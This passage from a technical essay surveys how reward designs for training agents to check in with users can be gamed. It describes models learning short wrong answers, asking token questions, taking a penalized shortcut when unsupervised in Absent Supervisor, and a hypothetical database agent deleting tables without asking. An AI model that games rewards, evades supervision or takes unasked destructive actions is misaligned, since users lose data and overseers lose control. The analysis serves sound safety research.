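The proxy point for a check-in score could also move with the agent's task score. An average check-in score of 0.8 might reflect careful questions from an agent that finishes most of its tasks, but empty ones from an agent that hands most of them back. To find the point, people would have to review the agent's questions at many combinations of the two scores.

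### Easy rewards crowd out hard ones

Combining rewards can lead to reward hacking even if each one is valid. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave equal weight to rewards for accuracy, format and length on math problems, and the model learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

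Their remedy raises the weight of any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three math tests was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with changing weights. Yet the average of accuracy, format and length was higher with fixed weights, at 75.4 compared with 66.8. A developer who compared the two trained models on that average would have picked the one that was less accurate at math.

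Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) compared more rules in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In one test, they rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct math answers and for replies under 200 tokens.

| Rule | Solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| Smaller of the two scores | 21.9% | 9 |
| Separate normalization | 21.7% | 9 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 22.2% | 9 |
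| Credit for brevity only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Under the four rules that combined the rewards without a gate, the model stopped working through the problems and guessed. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had proposed normalizing the rewards separately to prevent this kind of failure. The multiplier version adapted Moskovitz and colleagues' method, which had worked with GPT-2 but didn't work here.

For a simplified model of training, Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up favoring the easier reward if the rule treats both alike and pays for meeting just one. Their solution is a gate:

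reward = gate score × (1 + λ × other score) / (1 + λ)

To choose which reward should be the gate, they trained the model briefly on each reward alone and picked the one that changed its behavior least. They reasoned that exploiting a shortcut usually requires outputs the starting model would almost never produce. In every setting they evaluated, the reward that changed the model least was correctness.

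The test could pick the wrong gate for the database agent. If any stock question earns check-in credit, the check-in score is the easy reward, and the test would probably make completion the gate. With λ = 1, A would earn 0.76, C 0.55 and B 0.19, so C, the unasked deletion, would outscore B, the careful handback. With check-ins as the gate, A would earn 0.81, B 0.54 and C 0.10. This is the desired order, but it protects users only if the agent can't easily get a high check-in score.

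### Token questions

A *token question* is one that the agent asks only to earn credit for asking. Without finding out who uses the tables, the database agent might ask "Shall I go ahead with the cleanup?", get a yes and delete them all. Suppose this rollout scores 0.9 for checking in, as A does, and 0.9 for completion, because it took fewer steps. It then beats A under Llama 2's gate (0.9 to 0.8), the product (0.81 to 0.72) and the weighted sum with w = 2 (2.7 to 2.6). Strict priority favors it too, because the two rollouts tie on checking in and it scores higher on completion.

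The scorer therefore has to give token questions low scores. If it gave this one only 0.3, the rollout's product would fall to 0.27 and its weighted sum to 1.5, both far below A's. Llama 2's gate would still give the rollout the full 0.9.

In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) observed similar behavior with code tools. They rewarded a model for a correct math answer only if it had also used a tool. Tool use increased at first, but the model often went back to reasoning on its own and running a shallow check at the end.

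An agent can also ask questions that get no new information from the user. When Li and colleagues removed the ambiguity bonus from CIGAsk, the share of failed questions roughly doubled. In some failures, the model asked a question and then wrote a plausible answer itself instead of waiting for the user. In others, it only restated the request.

One defense is to score a question by how much the user's reply changes the agent's next action. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the probability of the agent's actual next action given the reply with its probability given a placeholder such as "No information found." The question's score is the average increase in log probability. An agent could exploit this by asking vague questions that draw long replies, so the researchers examined the highest-scoring 10% of turns. Of these, 58.8% asked for a specific missing detail, and 12.4%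 were generic questions such as "Could you tell me more?"

That result came from the full method, which gives the information reward less weight when the rollouts in a group differ in how well they did the task. Without this adjustment, the shares were 32.3% and 31.2%, and generic questions earned slightly more on average than specific ones. Conversations also grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

For requests for permission, shifting weight toward task success would again pressure the agent to avoid a no. The information measure could still be useful. A question would earn almost nothing if the agent would have deleted the tables whatever the user replied, but a lot if a no would make the agent hand the task back instead of deleting them, even though the reply makes no target answer more probable.

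However, InfoPO computes these probabilities with the policy being trained, so the policy can shift its own reward. CIGAsk uses a frozen copy instead. When Li and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with the current policy, the model asked about 23.3% of ambiguous queries, down from 87.3%.

Other defenses grade the question itself, much as Ask-F1's precision term penalizes irrelevant questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives equal weight to whether questions avoid redundancy, differ from each other, can be answered and are relevant to the task. A trick that raises one score tends to lower another. For example, a generic question that any user could answer loses points for diversity. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) penalizes questions that reuse the request's wording and rewards those with keywords linked to the type of missing information, though a policy could learn to insert the keywords.

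Developers can also use several scorers, so that the agent can't earn a high reward by exploiting the errors of just one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this approach, but Li, Woo and colleagues caution that the models in an ensemble share systematic errors. If every scorer was trained on examples in which polite questions were also good questions, they would probably all give a high score to a polite but token question.

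### When the agent never tries the safe option

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the agent tries. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* with the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments from 2017 that they presented to language models as text. In some of them, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score for the behavior the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in four environments.

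| Environment | Intended behavior | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a penalized shortcut even when nobody is watching | Took the shortcut when nobody was watching |
| Boat Race | Complete laps of a track | Moved back and forth over one rewarded tile |
| Island Navigation | Reach the goal without entering the water | Mostly headed into the water, though one 14B run reached the goal |
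| Distributional Shift | Reach the goal when the layout changes | Succeeded |

Çağatan and Zhao blame the failures on the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid heads for the nearest reward, and GRPO reinforces this before the model has tried anything else. In Boat Race, the clearest case, completing laps can earn a reward of about 50, but the 7B and 14B models settled at about 22 and never sampled the better strategy. Absent Supervisor is weaker evidence, because the training reward favors the shortcut when nobody is watching, so training would have steered the models away from the safe path even if they had tried it.

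Several fixes failed. Crediting individual steps instead of whole rollouts didn't help, because no rollout contained the safe behavior. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the unsafe strategy in Absent Supervisor. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference. A small bonus for more varied outputs changed nothing in the environments where training had failed, and a bonus ten times as large made the outputs incoherent.

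Another environment, Safe Interruptibility, tests whether an agent lets itself be shut down, which is close to accepting a user's no. Çağatan and Zhao tested existing models on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41.27, around the maximum, while GPT-5-mini got −17.77. But Qwen succeeded by accident. It mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up. A scorer that checked only whether an agent stopped would give full credit for the same kind of misunderstanding. Because Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any models on this environment, the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning makes agents resist interruption.

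### Groups in which no rollout asks

A capable database agent could get stuck in the same way, because it already knows how to delete tables. Suppose it asks in 1% of its rollouts and GRPO samples eight at a time. In 92% of groups, no rollout asks and all eight get a check-in score of 0.1. With no differences between those scores, a separate check-in reward teaches nothing. The effect on the policy depends on the rule:

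- Under a weighted sum, separate normalization or strict priority, the check-in scores cancel out. Completion alone decides, and training favors the most efficient unasked deletion.
- A product multiplies every completion score by 0.1, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this, so the result is the same.
- A Lagrange multiplier keeps rising while the agent breaks its limit, but it multiplies a difference of zero.
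- Llama 2's gate gives all eight rollouts 0.1, so the group doesn't change the policy.

The gate is therefore the least harmful rule in this situation, although it doesn't teach the agent to ask. The other rules keep reinforcing deletions made without asking, which could make already rare questions even rarer. A critic doesn't solve the problem, because it learns to predict the low check-in score and the advantage shrinks to zero. Kong and colleagues likewise acknowledge that no reward for gathering information can help if every sampled rollout is degenerate.

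### What a supervised warm start changes

A *supervised warm start* trains the model to imitate examples before reinforcement learning begins. If this raised the share of rollouts that ask from 1% to 20%, the share of groups without a question would fall from 92% to 17%. Most groups would then include both rollouts that ask and rollouts that don't, which the check-in reward could score differently.

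According to *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), imitation alone gives a model the ability to ask questions but doesn't teach it to judge whether a question is necessary. CIGAsk's warm start used about 1,300 conversations containing clarifications, but the model asked no questions on the test set until after reinforcement learning. It presumably asked occasionally during reinforcement learning, or the bonus would have had nothing to reinforce.

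The choice of warm-start examples also matters, as it did for BAO. Zhang and colleagues compared warm starts for tool use and got the best final results from 4,000 examples with at least nine tool calls each. The worst results came from 22,000 examples with at most one call each. Two existing datasets with mostly one or two calls per example did no better than no warm start. Nine questions per task would be too many for a user, but the result suggests that examples in which the agent asks once as a formality could teach it to ask token questions.

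*Sibyl* (2026) selects training examples more carefully to teach a small model when to consult a larger one. It takes the small model's failed rollouts, finds steps where one intervention by the larger model could have reversed the outcome, and replaces the actions at those steps with requests for help. It mixes these with successful rollouts that needed no help, so the small model also learns when to act alone. A developer could do the same for the database agent by putting a question just before the deletion. The developer would have to choose steps by whether asking prevents harm, because asking permission seldom rescues a failed task.

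A warm start can also lower performance. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), plain GRPO scored 72.0 on one version of a tool-use benchmark without a warm start and 62.5 with one. The paper's own method did better with a warm start. That method compares turns from different rollouts that have reached the same state, and the warm start made such matches about twice as common.

The examples and simulations must also include users who say no. If every user approves, training never produces rollout B, so the agent can't learn from any reward to hand the task back after a refusal.
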